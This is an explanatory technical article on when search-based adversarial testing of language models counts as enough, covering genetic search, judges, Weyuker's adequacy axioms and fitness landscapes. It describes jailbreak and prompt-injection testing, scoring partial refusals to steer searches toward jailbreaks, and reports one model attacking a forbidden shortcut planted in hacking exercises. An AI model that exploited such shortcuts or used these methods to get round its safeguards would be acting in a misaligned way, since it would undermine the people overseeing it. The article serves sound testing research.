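# Adequacy criteria for search-based adversarial testing of language models

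## Testing a language model by search, and the question of when to stop

Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to generate software tests. The algorithm runs a batch of inputs, scores each by how close it came to making the software fail, and varies the best ones to produce the next batch. Engineers have used the method on ordinary programs for decades, and researchers have applied it to large language models since about 2023. The system under test is the model together with any filters and any system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text). The results depend on which of these parts are present. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, cover the main model without the safeguards that surround it in the product, so their results apply to a different system from the one customers use.

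An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is enough. For an ordinary program, the rule might be that the tests have executed every branch in the code. A language model performs much the same arithmetic whatever the prompt, so testers learn little about its behaviour from which branches were executed, and they need another way to decide when to stop.

### What goes in, what comes out, and what counts as a failure

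A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Toxic Can You Get?* that the model produces its answer one token at a time, predicting each new token from all the earlier ones. The prediction gives each possible token a probability, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token and produce quite different answers.

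Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment that put one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. The variation occurs because servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.

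A tester can tolerate changes in wording if the verdict stays the same, and it usually does. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that, with random sampling switched off, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, while the verdict flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Verdicts vary more with sampling on. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew different verdicts in different runs. The grader, rather than the model, caused some of those flips. Even so, one run of a prompt is a single draw, and for the model Larsen studied most closely, it matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time.

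*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants that recommend places to go, including an industrial system from BMW. For example, if a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, the assistant fails by offering a Chinese restaurant, one rated 3.5, or one that does not exist. In safety testing, the failure of interest is often a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards exist to prevent. People can disagree about whether an output qualifies. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic disputed a jailbreak that others claimed shortly after the launch of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic later published a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

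### One generation of a genetic search

The search that Sorokin and colleagues ran on the car assistants operates on lists of feature values rather than directly on sentences. The features describe three things: content (type of venue, cuisine, rating, parking), style (politeness, slang) and small disturbances such as a missing word or a filler like "hm". Thirteen features gave 11,664,000 combinations. A campaign is one complete run of a search, from its starting inputs to the end of its budget. The budget is the number of queries or the time that the tester allows, here three hours. A campaign covered about 1,000 tests, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the possible combinations.

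The campaign begins with a population of 20 random combinations. Fixed rules remove nonsense, such as a choice of cuisine at a hospital. A second language model turns each combination into something a driver might say, so "bar, Italian, rating 4, polite" becomes a polite request for an Italian bar. The assistant answers, and each answer receives two scores, one for its wording and one for how well the venue fits the request. Good answers score near 1, so the search looks for low scores, which mark the requests that came closest to making the assistant fail.

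The next step is selection, the choice of parents. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) describes a common method in which the algorithm draws two members of the population at random and usually picks the fitter one, repeating the draw until it has enough parents. This gives weaker candidates some chance of being selected. If the best few took over at once, the whole population would soon consist of variants of one request.

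Crossover then exchanges features between parents. For example, swapping the cuisines of "restaurant, Italian, rating 4" and "bar, German, rating 5" yields "restaurant, German, rating 4" and "bar, Italian, rating 5". Mutation changes single features at random with a low probability, and might turn the original Italian restaurant into a French bakery. The new combinations become requests, and the assistant answers them. To complete the generation, the algorithm keeps the 20 that score best on its search objective.

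The search keeps an archive alongside the population. In the original version, the archive recorded every test, and the researchers extracted the failures at the end. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses the archive to guide the search. The archive now holds failing requests that differ enough from those already in it, and the search favors new candidates that are farther from them. The researchers made this change because the earlier search had concentrated on the regions with the most failures and so found only a narrow set of failure types.

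Corbo and colleagues looked for toxic replies with an evolution strategy, which does not use crossover. Their search keeps one parent prompt at a time. A second language model rephrases it in several ways, and the rephrasing that draws the most toxic reply becomes the next parent. They left out crossover because it does not suit whole prompts that have to stay meaningful. The car-assistant search avoids that difficulty by swapping features before writing the sentence.

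Simulated annealing also holds one current input and tries one random small change at a time. It accepts every improvement and some changes for the worse, often at the start and less often as a control value called the temperature falls. (This is unrelated to the model's sampling temperature.) Accepting worse inputs gives annealing a chance to move on from an input that no small change improves, where a simple hill climb, which accepts only improvements, would get stuck.

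These algorithms are decades older than language models. McMinn traces their use in testing to Miller and Spooner, who in 1976 combined program runs with numerical search to find inputs that would make a program follow a chosen path. Korel extended the idea in 1990. During the 1990s, researchers began testing software with genetic algorithms, which John Holland had conceived in the late 1960s. In 2010 Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri created EvoSuite, which evolves tests for Java programs until they cover as much of the code as possible. Researchers began applying these kinds of algorithms to language models in 2023. Much of the early work that *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews aimed to get past safeguards, some of it with genetic algorithms. The software-testing frameworks that this section describes followed in 2025 and 2026.

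### Steering, deciding and stopping

The fitness function guides the search by scoring how close each input came to causing a failure. The score has to be graded, because the algorithm can't rank passing inputs if it only has a pass or fail for each. The oracle decides whether an output counts as a failure, and it has to give a yes or a no. In their safety tests, Sorokin and colleagues had a language model grade answers from 0 to 1 during the search, then used a separate yes-or-no grading to determine which tests had failed.

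For the car assistants, they used one set of scores for both jobs and called a test a failure if either score fell below 0.75. The result can depend on how features are weighted. The score for fit gives the type of venue a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of 1. Suppose the driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a particular rating, and the assistant returns a Chinese restaurant with exactly that rating. Dividing the matched weight by the total weight gives (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. That is not below the threshold, so the test would pass on this score alone, even though the researchers give the wrong cuisine as an example of a failure.

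A judge is a language model or classifier that serves as the oracle, the fitness function or both. Judges make mistakes. The one in *STELLAR* had an F1 score of 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation, where 1 is perfect and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. When one judge does both jobs, as the toxicity classifier does for Corbo and colleagues, the search moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, even by mistake, and the same judge then confirms the result. Cohen's review of the maturity of search-based testing lists automatic oracle construction as an open challenge.

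The adequacy criterion is separate from both. A search with a definite target, such as one branch in a program, can stop when it reaches that target. A search for any failure has no such end point and usually stops when it runs out of time or queries, which gives no reason to think the testing was sufficient.

### When a search finds nothing

A confirmed failing input proves that a failure exists, but a test or campaign that finds no failure (a null result) proves much less. The model may be sound, but it is also possible that the search was too weak to reach the failures, the judge missed failures that did occur, or the budget was too small.

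A search can find nothing simply because its budget was too small. McMinn's example is a short program that classifies triangles, with one branch that runs only when all three sides are equal. If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 100, a random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that branch. A thousand random tests would miss it about nine times in ten, even though it is reachable.

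A positive control, which is a system known to contain a failure, helps to tell these explanations apart because the tester can measure how often the test procedure finds that failure. One test in OpenAI's system card comes close to having such a control, although it is a fixed test and not a search. The testers planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking exercises. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can provoke the behaviour and that the grading can detect it, which makes Astra's zero much more informative. Some other temptation might still have worked on Astra, and OpenAI states that the zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

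### Four claims that testers make

One input is enough to show that a failure exists, provided the oracle is sound and the tester repeats the run enough times to rule out a fluke verdict. Search is well suited to showing this because it does not matter how the tester found the input.

To support the claim "This model is safer than that one", a tester compares attack success rates, the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which a test procedure produced a failure. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 curated attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI reports estimated success rates of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Such figures should include the number of attempts, since more attempts mean more successes, and the origin of the tests. OpenAI's own fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed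 to defeat earlier GPT models, and the company says it therefore expected those earlier models to do worse. Some of Astra's lead on that set may come from the choice of prompts.

The claim that failures are rarer than some rate x only has meaning relative to an input distribution, the probabilities with which a test procedure, or real use, produces each input. Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from its model Mythos 5.1. That figure applies only to the traffic it monitored, and is accurate only to the extent that the monitoring detects those actions. A search produces a very different distribution, which deliberately favours failures and shifts as the campaign goes on. The error this shift causes in a risk estimate is called adaptive bias. In the safety tests of *STELLAR*, between 27% and 80% of the search's tests failed,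 depending on the model, but those figures don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. Some testers instead want to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a failure not seen before, which also depends on the distribution that input comes from.

Sorokin and colleagues call their search budget sufficient because the ratio of failures to tests levelled off, which is in effect a claim that the model has been tested enough. The inference is weak. For GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model in their safety tests, the ratio settled at 27%, so roughly one new test in four was still failing when time ran out. A level ratio shows that the search was finding failures at a steady rate, whether those failures were new or repeats of old ones.

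To tell new failures from old ones, testers sort failing inputs into failure clusters and treat each cluster as one kind of failure. They can then report coverage, the share of a stated list of items that the tests exercise. The items here are clusters, but they can also be code branches, combinations of features, or safety claims. The *STELLAR* search covered 98% of the clusters on GPT-5-Chat. However, the list of clusters came from pooling the failures that the search and its rival methods had found, so the score leaves out any kind of failure that all of them missed.

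## Theory: what a criterion for enough testing must satisfy

Stopping a campaign after three hours, or when the failure ratio levels off, does not establish that it tested enough. Since the 1970s, software engineers have looked for an argument that testing was sufficient. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors. The proof is sound, but it needs a premise that testers can hardly ever establish, so later theorists settled for asking which criteria are at least reasonable.

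### One rule, three uses

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a criterion as a function of a program, its specification and a set of tests. The function returns true or false when used as a stopping rule, and a number from 0 to 1 when used as a measurement. A criterion can also be a generator, which takes only the program and the specification and returns all adequate test sets.

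Suppose a tester has a list of ten harm categories and wants a prompt from each. A test set that covers seven of them scores 0.7 on a measurement, and under a stopping rule that requires all ten, testing continues. A generator would produce any set with at least one prompt per category. Choosing a threshold turns a measurement into a stopping rule, but the theory doesn't determine whether that threshold should be 0.7 or 1. Zhu and colleagues treat generating and checking as mathematically equivalent because both pick out the same test sets, but the work involved can differ greatly. A tester can easily run the prompts in a set to check whether any of them jailbreaks the model, but that check doesn't provide a method for finding such a prompt.

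The criterion also determines what the tester has to record. For statement coverage, the tester records which statements ran. For mutation adequacy, the tester plants artificial faults in copies of the program (the mutants) and compares their outputs with the original's to count the faults the tests detect. Stopping after a set number of queries requires only a counter, but stopping when no new failure appears requires an oracle and a way to tell new failures from old ones.

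### When passing the tests would prove correctness

Fix a program and its specification. Write OK(d) if the program behaves correctly on input d, and call a test set successful if OK holds for every input in it. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, puts Goodenough and Gerhart's two definitions into logical notation. In words, they are:

- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that meet it agree, so that either all of them are successful or none is.
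- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program fails on some input, at least one test set that meets the criterion is unsuccessful.

People often paraphrase validity as requiring that, for every fault, some qualifying test set reveals it. The formal definition is weaker, because the unsuccessful test set it requires may reveal a different fault.

Suppose that a criterion is both reliable and valid, and that a test set T meets it and is successful. By the theorem, the program is then correct on every input. If the program failed on some input, then by validity some test set that meets the criterion would be unsuccessful. By reliability, T would have the same result as that set, so T would be unsuccessful too, which contradicts our assumption.

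The two conditions are hard to meet together, even when a model accepts only four prompts, a, b, c and d, and fails only on d. The criterion "any two prompts" is valid because {a, d} exposes the failure, but it isn't reliable because {a, b} misses it. "Any two of a, b and c" is reliable because every such pair passes, but it isn't valid because none of them exposes the failure. "Any set that contains d" is both valid and reliable, but only someone who already knew that the model fails on d would have a reason to choose it.

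Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program fails on some input but passes every test set that meets the criterion. Those test sets all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable. Showing that a criterion has just one of the two properties is therefore little reason to prefer it.

A criterion with both properties is useful, but nobody can check that it has them without knowing the faults. If the program is correct, every criterion has both, because no input fails and all test sets pass. If the program is faulty, a criterion has both only when at least one test set meets it and every such set fails. To know which case applies, the tester must already know whether the program is correct, which is what the testing was meant to find out. Retraining can also change whether a criterion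 has both properties. If it moves the failure in the toy model from d to a, "any set that contains d" is no longer reliable, since {d} passes and {a, d} fails. Bougé describes testing under this theorem as a special kind of proof, in which running the tests is the calculable part and the rest is proving that the criterion is good enough. Howden had concluded in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements.

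Weyuker and Ostrand suggested dividing the inputs into groups that are uniform with respect to correctness, so that if the program handles one member of a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. One test per group would then be enough. Anyone who tests one prompt per harm category and reports the category as safe is making this kind of assumption, which is a very strong one for language models. Even a group containing a single prompt may not be uniform, because the same prompt can get different verdicts in different runs. Defining an input as the prompt, the random seed and everything else that affects the output would give OK(d) a definite value again. But a tester outside the company can't set all of these, because they include how many other requests the server is processing.

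### Weyuker's axioms and three stopping rules

In 1986 Elaine Weyuker approached the matter from the other end, by listing properties that any reasonable criterion should have. She had in mind criteria that look at a program's code. The application to language models below is analysis from her axioms, not a published result. It concerns three rules:

- *Query count*: stop after at least N queries, counting repeats.
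- *No new failure*: stop when the last k queries have revealed no kind of failure that the campaign had not already seen.
- *Category coverage*: stop when the tests include at least one prompt from every harm category on a list.

**Applicability** requires that every program have some adequate test set. Query count meets this axiom, and so does category coverage if someone can write a prompt for each category. A variant that demands a harmful *output* in each category would fail it, because no amount of testing would be enough for a model that never produces such outputs. Zhu and colleagues report that a family of code-based criteria proposed by Rapps and Weyuker in 1985, which follow data through a program, failed this axiom and had to be redefined. The no-new-failure criterion meets it if there are only finitely many kinds of failure. With m kinds, at most m blocks of k queries can contain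 a discovery, so the campaign stops by query (m + 1)k at the latest. If the testers keep splitting failures into finer kinds, the campaign may never stop.

**Non-exhaustive applicability** requires that, for at least one program, some test set be adequate without containing every input. All three rules meet this requirement, which excludes "test every possible prompt" as a criterion.

**Monotonicity** requires that an adequate test set stay adequate when the tester adds more tests. In the lecture slides *Properties of Criteria*, Memon mentions in this context the rule of stopping when testing finds fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 hours. If 1,000 hours that meet this threshold are followed by 1,000 that don't, adequate testing becomes inadequate. The "no new failure" rule, which stops testing after k consecutive queries without a new failure, violates the axiom in the same way because the next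 query may reveal one. The rule also depends on the order of the tests, so adequacy under it isn't a property of the test set alone. For example, if k is 3 and one of four tests reveals a failure, testing stops after the fourth test when the failing test comes first, but continues when it comes third.

Weyuker held that correctness plays no role in adequacy, because the thoroughness of the tests is separate from whether the program passed them. On this view, a new failure does not make the tests inadequate, even if a sensible tester would reopen the question. Mutation adequacy in its original form required correct outputs and therefore broke monotonicity, so she proposed dropping that requirement. Parrish and Zweben later tried to keep it by applying monotonicity only to test sets on which the software is correct. The language-model rule could be changed so that a campaign stays adequate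 once it has had k clean queries in a row. This would restore monotonicity under added queries but disregard any later failure.

**Inadequacy of the empty set** means that an untested program is not adequately tested. All three rules meet this if N and k are at least 1 and the list has at least one category. Without k, the condition "no new failure has appeared" would be true before testing began.

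### What retraining does to an old test set

The other four axioms are negative, meaning that adequacy does not automatically carry over from one program to another. Each is also existential, so a single example where adequacy fails to carry over is enough to satisfy it.

**Antiextensionality** is the axiom that two programs can give the same output on every input and still need different tests. For example, a set of tests that runs every statement of one sorting program may run only half the statements of another. Kaiser and Perry (1988) note in *INFUSE Test Management* that the axiom makes sense for criteria based on code but not for criteria based on a specification, since equivalent programs have the same specification. All three stopping rules break the axiom because they can depend only on the number of prompts, the categories of the prompts and the failures observed. The first two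 don't depend on the model, and the third is the same for two models that behave identically.

That is not a fault in a black-box tester, but the axiom has a consequence for anyone who uses a criterion based on the model's internal activity. Suppose the criterion is that every neuron must have been active at least once, and an old test set achieves this. A retrained model could give exactly the same answers through different internal activity, leaving some neurons idle throughout the old tests. The old set would have to be measured again, and perhaps extended, even though users would see no change. The case for re-measuring is stronger in practice, because a tester can know only that the two models agree on the prompts tried, not that they agree on every input.

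Under **general multiple change**, two programs of the same shape can need different tests. Programs have the same shape if one can turn into the other by swapping constants, comparison operators or arithmetic operators. A model's weights are constants, so retraining it without altering its architecture preserves its shape in Weyuker's sense. Of the eight axioms, this one describes retraining most closely. Query count and category coverage violate it because the number of prompts and the categories they cover stay the same whichever weights are loaded. The "no new failure" criterion satisfies it because prompts that exposed no new kind of failure on the old model may expose one on the retrained model.

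A team that relies on either of the first two rules can therefore rerun an old prompt set on a new model and automatically count the set as adequate. But a search may have tuned those prompts to the old model's weaknesses, much as attacker models did for OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set.

### A model behind a filter

Under the **antidecomposition** axiom, tests can be adequate for a whole program but inadequate for one of its parts. Memon illustrates this with a general sorting routine inside a program that only ever passes it two numbers. In the extreme case, the program never reaches the part. This happens with a language model when an input filter blocks every test prompt. The product has then received its N queries, covered its categories and shown no failure, but no prompt has reached the model. All three rules satisfy the axiom because none would count the empty set as adequate for the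 model.

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, objected that axioms stated in this existential form describe the worst case and not the general one. He proposed judging a component's tests against the inputs that the larger system can actually pass to it. Under his definition, tests can be adequate for a component alone but not for its use in the system, or the reverse. Suppose a team tests a model without the product's filter, using one prompt per category. If the filter would block the team's fraud prompt but let other fraud prompts through, the tests cover fraud for the model alone but not for the model as the product uses it. Conversely, if the filter blocked every fraud prompt, a test set with no fraud prompts could be adequate for the model inside this product, but it would become inadequate if someone sold access to the model without the filter.

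Under **anticomposition**, tests can be adequate for each of two parts but inadequate for the parts together. Suppose a privacy filter removes health details from messages before the model sees them. A user mentions a penicillin allergy and asks which antibiotic is usual for some infection. The filter removes the allergy, and the model recommends penicillin, a sensible answer to the message it received. Both parts have met their own specifications, but the product has recommended penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

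Kaiser and Perry give a counting argument for the same axiom. If one part has p paths through it and the other has q, the combination may have as many as p × q. A filter that can pass, rewrite or block a prompt, combined with ten harm categories, gives 30 combinations. Ten prompts, one per category, might trigger all three filter outcomes but would still exercise at most ten of the 30. Under category coverage, those prompts would be adequate for the filter, the model and the product, so category coverage breaks the axiom. Query count breaks it too. The "no new failure" criterion satisfies the axiom, because the penicillin answer counts as a new failure of the product even if testing the parts separately revealed none. To make a coverage rule sensitive to the combination, a team could require tests of each category under every filter outcome possible for it.

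| Axiom | Query count | No new failure | Category coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | meets | meets, if kinds of failure are finite | meets |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | meets | meets | meets |
| Monotonicity | meets | breaks | meets |
| Inadequacy of the empty set | meets | meets | meets |
| Antiextensionality | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| General multiple change | breaks | meets | breaks |
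| Antidecomposition | meets | meets | meets |
| Anticomposition | breaks | meets | breaks |

The "no new failure" rule violates monotonicity, and satisfies general multiple change and anticomposition, because its result depends on what the system did. The other two rules satisfy monotonicity because they would give the same result on any model. According to course notes from Simon Fraser University, the two common criteria in industry for when to stop testing are running out of time and running out of money, and both are inadequate. A query count is equivalent to the money criterion, with the budget divided by the price per query.

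### Useless criteria that meet the axioms

Counting entries in such a table is a bad way to pick a stopping rule, because a rule can meet every axiom and still have nothing to do with finding failures. Under a criterion Memon presents, every program has a unique number, and a test set is adequate if it includes that number. The equivalent for language models would give each system a serial number and require one prompt to consist of that number. This rule meets all eight axioms. Two systems that behave identically have different serial numbers, so it meets even antiextensionality, which all three rules above fail.

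Zweben and Gourlay, and separately Hamlet, raised this kind of objection in 1989. Weyuker's axioms could not distinguish between most existing criteria, and the three critics doubted that an axiomatic approach could give a useful comparison. Weyuker had already conceded a good deal in a 1988 paper, which added three axioms. Under these, renaming a program's variables must not change which tests are adequate; for every n, some program must need exactly n tests; and adequate tests must execute every statement that can be executed. The first rules out the serial-number criterion, though a version that numbers programs after standardising their variable names would still satisfy it. But according to Kaiser and Perry, the point of the 1988 paper was that some criteria meet all eleven axioms and are still irrelevant to detecting errors. The statement axiom adds little for a language model, since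 almost any prompt executes nearly all the code.

The axioms have exposed real mistakes, including the flaws in the data-flow criteria and in the original definition of mutation adequacy. They can give reasons to reject a criterion or to ask what it leaves out, but they were never enough to recommend one.

Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with scores doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1993, Zhu and Hall proposed five axioms for such scores: no tests should score 0; exhaustive testing should score 1; more tests should never lower the score; the scores of a growing series of test sets should approach the score of all of them combined; and a given batch of tests should add less the more testing has already been done. The number of distinct prompts tried divided by a fixed number N, capped at 1, meets all five axioms if at least N distinct prompts exist, yet a tester can score 1 by sending N slightly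 different greetings.

### Adequacy belongs to the tests and the oracle together

So far OK(d) has meant that the program behaved correctly on input d. Testers of language models use a judge's verdict instead, so the conclusion of Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem becomes that the judge would pass the model on every input. If the judge passes everything, every criterion is both reliable and valid, because no input fails and all test sets agree.

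Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, argue that earlier theorists drew misleading conclusions because they left the oracle implicit. They call an oracle complete if it passes every correct result, and so raises no false alarms, and sound if it passes only correct results, and so misses no incorrect result. They add that oracles are rarely sound in practice. A judge with an F1 score below 1, such as the one in the car-assistant study, must lack at least one of these properties.

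In their example, which of two criteria is better depends on the oracle. A small program should output 0 at the first step and the previous step's input at each later step, but it mistakenly doubles each input when storing it. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. One criterion requires all 100 one-step tests, and the other requires a single two-step test. If the oracle checks only the output, the one-step tests find nothing, because the doubled number doesn't appear until the second step. The two-step test has a 99% chance of finding the fault, missing it only when the first input is 0. If the oracle also checks the stored value, the one-step tests are certain to find the fault, while the two-step test has a 99.99% chance, missing it only when both inputs are 0.

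A model acting as an agent could easily write a wrong figure into a file at the first step and report it only later. A judge that reads only the model's replies needs long conversations to catch this error, while one that also reads the action log can catch it in short ones. A claim that short conversations are enough is therefore incomplete until the tester says what the judge could see.

Dependence on the judge is most awkward for the no-new-failure rule, because a worse judge lets the tester stop sooner. Suppose, for simplicity, that each query has a constant 5% chance of producing a new kind of failure. With a judge that misses nothing, the probability of 50 queries in a row with no new failure reported is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. With a judge that misses half of the failures, the probability for the same model is 0.975 to the power 50, or about 28%.

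Staats and colleagues define a complete adequacy criterion as one that applies to a test set and an oracle as a pair, and they recast mutation testing this way. The pair is adequate if, for every mutant, there is a test on which the oracle signals a fault. A weaker oracle therefore needs more or better tests. For language models, the mutants would be positive controls with planted failures, and a set of prompts and a judge would be adequate only if together they detected every planted failure.

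## Theory: how a fitness function guides search, and what a failed search shows

A search beats random guessing only if near misses score better than distant ones. Software testers have long had such a score for reaching a chosen branch of a program. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and the ways it fails also occur when a judge scores a language model.

### Scoring an input that misses a branch

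Baars, Harman and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Search-Based Testing*, set out the standard fitness function, which has two parts. The *approach level* is the number of decisions on the way to the target that the run never reached. The *branch distance* measures how close the program came to going the right way at the decision where it turned off. If that decision tests whether a equals b, the distance d is 0 when they are equal and |a − b| + 1 otherwise. The score is

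approach level + d/(d + 1),

and the search tries to bring it down to 0.

In a program whose only decision is "if x == 1000", the approach level is always 0. When x is 0, the distance is 1,001 and the score is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999. When x is 999, the distance is 2 and the score is 0.667. McMinn describes Korel's alternating variable method, a local search that changes one input slightly up and down, then takes larger steps in whichever direction helped. If each step is double the last, this search gets from 0 to 1,023 in ten steps and then turns back towards 1,000. A random guess among all 32-bit integers would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries.

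The fraction d/(d + 1) is always below 1, so getting past one more decision outweighs any improvement in distance. Baars and colleagues use an example with three nested decisions: x must equal 0, then y must equal z, then x must equal z. The input (5, 3, 3) fails at the first decision and scores 2 + 6/7, or 2.86. The input (0, 3, 9) has a larger branch distance but fails at the second decision, so it scores only 1 + 7/8, or 1.88.

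### The flag problem

Now suppose the program first stores the result of "x == 1000" in a true-or-false variable, called a flag, and later branches on the flag. The program behaves as before, but the branch distance now compares only true with false, so every wrong x has a distance of 1 and a score of 1/2.

| x | Score for "if x == 1000" | Score with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
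| 990 | 0.917 | 0.5 |
| 999 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 |

A *plateau* is a region where neighbouring inputs all have the same score. McMinn reports that genetic search does no better than random search on the plateaus a flag creates. One remedy, by Harman and colleagues, is to rewrite a copy of the program so that the branch tests "x == 1000" directly. The tester uses this copy to find the input, then discards the copy.

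A search of a language model is in the same position when its judge returns only "refused" or "complied". Every refused prompt gets the same score, so the algorithm in effect chooses parents at random until a prompt succeeds. The tester can't rewrite the model to expose a hidden distance, but can use a judge that grades answers on a scale, as Sorokin and colleagues and Corbo and colleagues did. A refusal that reveals part of the forbidden information can then score higher than a complete refusal, so the algorithm can favor prompts that come closer to succeeding.

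A judge with only a few grades still leaves large plateaus. McMinn shows this for a program with two decisions before the target and a score that counts only how many of them an input gets right. All inputs fall on three flat levels, and the score gives no guidance on how to get from one level to the next. A judge with three grades (refusal, partial answer and full answer) has the same weakness.

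Because a language model's answers vary, a tester can also turn a yes-or-no verdict into a graded score by running each prompt several times and using the share of runs that failed. This takes many queries when failures are rare. If one prompt makes the model fail in 1% of runs and another in 3%, ten runs of each will show no failure for either prompt about two-thirds of the time.

Even a finely graded judge gives little guidance if small changes to a prompt change the score unpredictably. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a search method for improving prompts, measured how far apart in meaning two prompts could be before their scores stopped resembling each other. This distance was 0.66 on the paper's scale for one task and only 0.17 to 0.18 for two others. The measurements cover 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of which had already done well in the search, and the score was task accuracy. They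 show that how smoothly scores change with meaning differs a good deal between tasks, but they don't measure this for safety tests.

### Local optima and deceptive scores

*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) defines a fitness landscape by the possible inputs, a rule for which inputs are neighbours, and the score. An input's neighbours are usually those that one mutation can produce from it. A *local optimum* is an input that scores better than all its neighbours but worse than some input elsewhere.

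The program with three nested decisions has local optima. The input (0, 7, 7) passes the first two decisions and scores 0.889 (8/9), while the only input that reaches the target is (0, 0, 0). Changing x alone makes the run fail at the first decision, and changing y or z alone makes it fail at the second, so every change to a single variable worsens the score. A search that could change y and z together would not get stuck, because (0, 6, 6) scores 0.875, which is lower and therefore better. Likewise, a search that replaces one word of a prompt at a time may stop where one that rephrases whole sentences would keep improving. A null result can therefore be due to the mutations even when the score is sound.

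A fitness function is *deceptive* when improving the score leads away from the target. In McMinn's example, a program sets r to 0 if d is 0 and to 1/d otherwise, and then tests whether r equals 0. Only d = 0 reaches the target branch. But raising d from 10 to 100 lowers r from 0.1 to 0.01, which improves the score, so the search keeps increasing d.

Suppose the score for a language model's reply counts alarming words. A refusal that describes the dangers of a poison at length would outscore a short, calm answer containing usable instructions. The search would then favour prompts that draw longer and longer warnings, and the tester would see scores rise as the search moved away from prompts that elicit harmful answers.

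Researchers have measured this trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. *Less is more?* (2025) and its successor, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. Rewards in this field are usually dense, giving points for many intermediate states and actions. Dense rewards make learning easier but bias the strategies agents learn. Agents given a sparse reward for keeping the network uncompromised defended it better and trained more reliably.

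That is a reason to distrust elaborate scores, but a yes-or-no judge is still a poor guide to rare failures. The sparse reward worked because agents could get it often during training, whereas a search for a rare jailbreak may never get a "complied" verdict.

A fitness gradient is also only as reliable as the grader that scores the outputs. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a search may be credited for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the model.

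### Annealing and guarantees in the limit

Simulated annealing can leave a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a new input that scores worse than the current one. If the new input scores worse by Δ, the probability of accepting it is exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. With Δ = 0.1, the probability is about 1 in 7 at T = 0.05 and about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.01, where the search is effectively a hill climb. On a plateau, Δ is 0 and the probability is 1, so annealing accepts every move and wanders at random.

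In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek proved how slowly the temperature must fall for the search to end up among the best-scoring inputs with probability approaching 1. Let D be the depth of the deepest local optimum that isn't one of the best inputs, where depth is the least the score must worsen on the way to a better input. The temperature T_k at step k must fall towards 0, but slowly enough that the sum of exp(−D/T_k) over all steps is infinite. Each term is roughly the chance of escaping that optimum at step k, so an infinite sum means the search never loses the ability to escape.

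For the schedule T_k = c/log(1 + k), each term equals 1/(1 + k)^(D/c). The sum of these terms is infinite exactly when c is at least D.

This cooling is very slow. If scores run from 0 to 1 and D is 0.5, the fastest schedule of this form that satisfies the theorem has c = 0.5. Under that schedule, the temperature is still 0.072 after 1,000 queries, about the length of a car-assistant campaign. It takes about 22,000 queries to reach 0.05 and about 5 × 10²¹ to reach 0.01. The tester also wouldn't know D, since finding it requires knowing the landscape's structure.

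A tester only needs the search to visit a failing input once, not to settle there. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) considers the probability that annealing has not yet visited a best-scoring input. This probability shrinks to 0 as the number of steps grows, but for very long runs, the mathematical guarantee is better for a random walk that ignores the score. The constants in these bounds are often larger than the total number of inputs, and Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call the results "largely irrelevant" in practice. The analysis can't show that annealing is better than trying every input.

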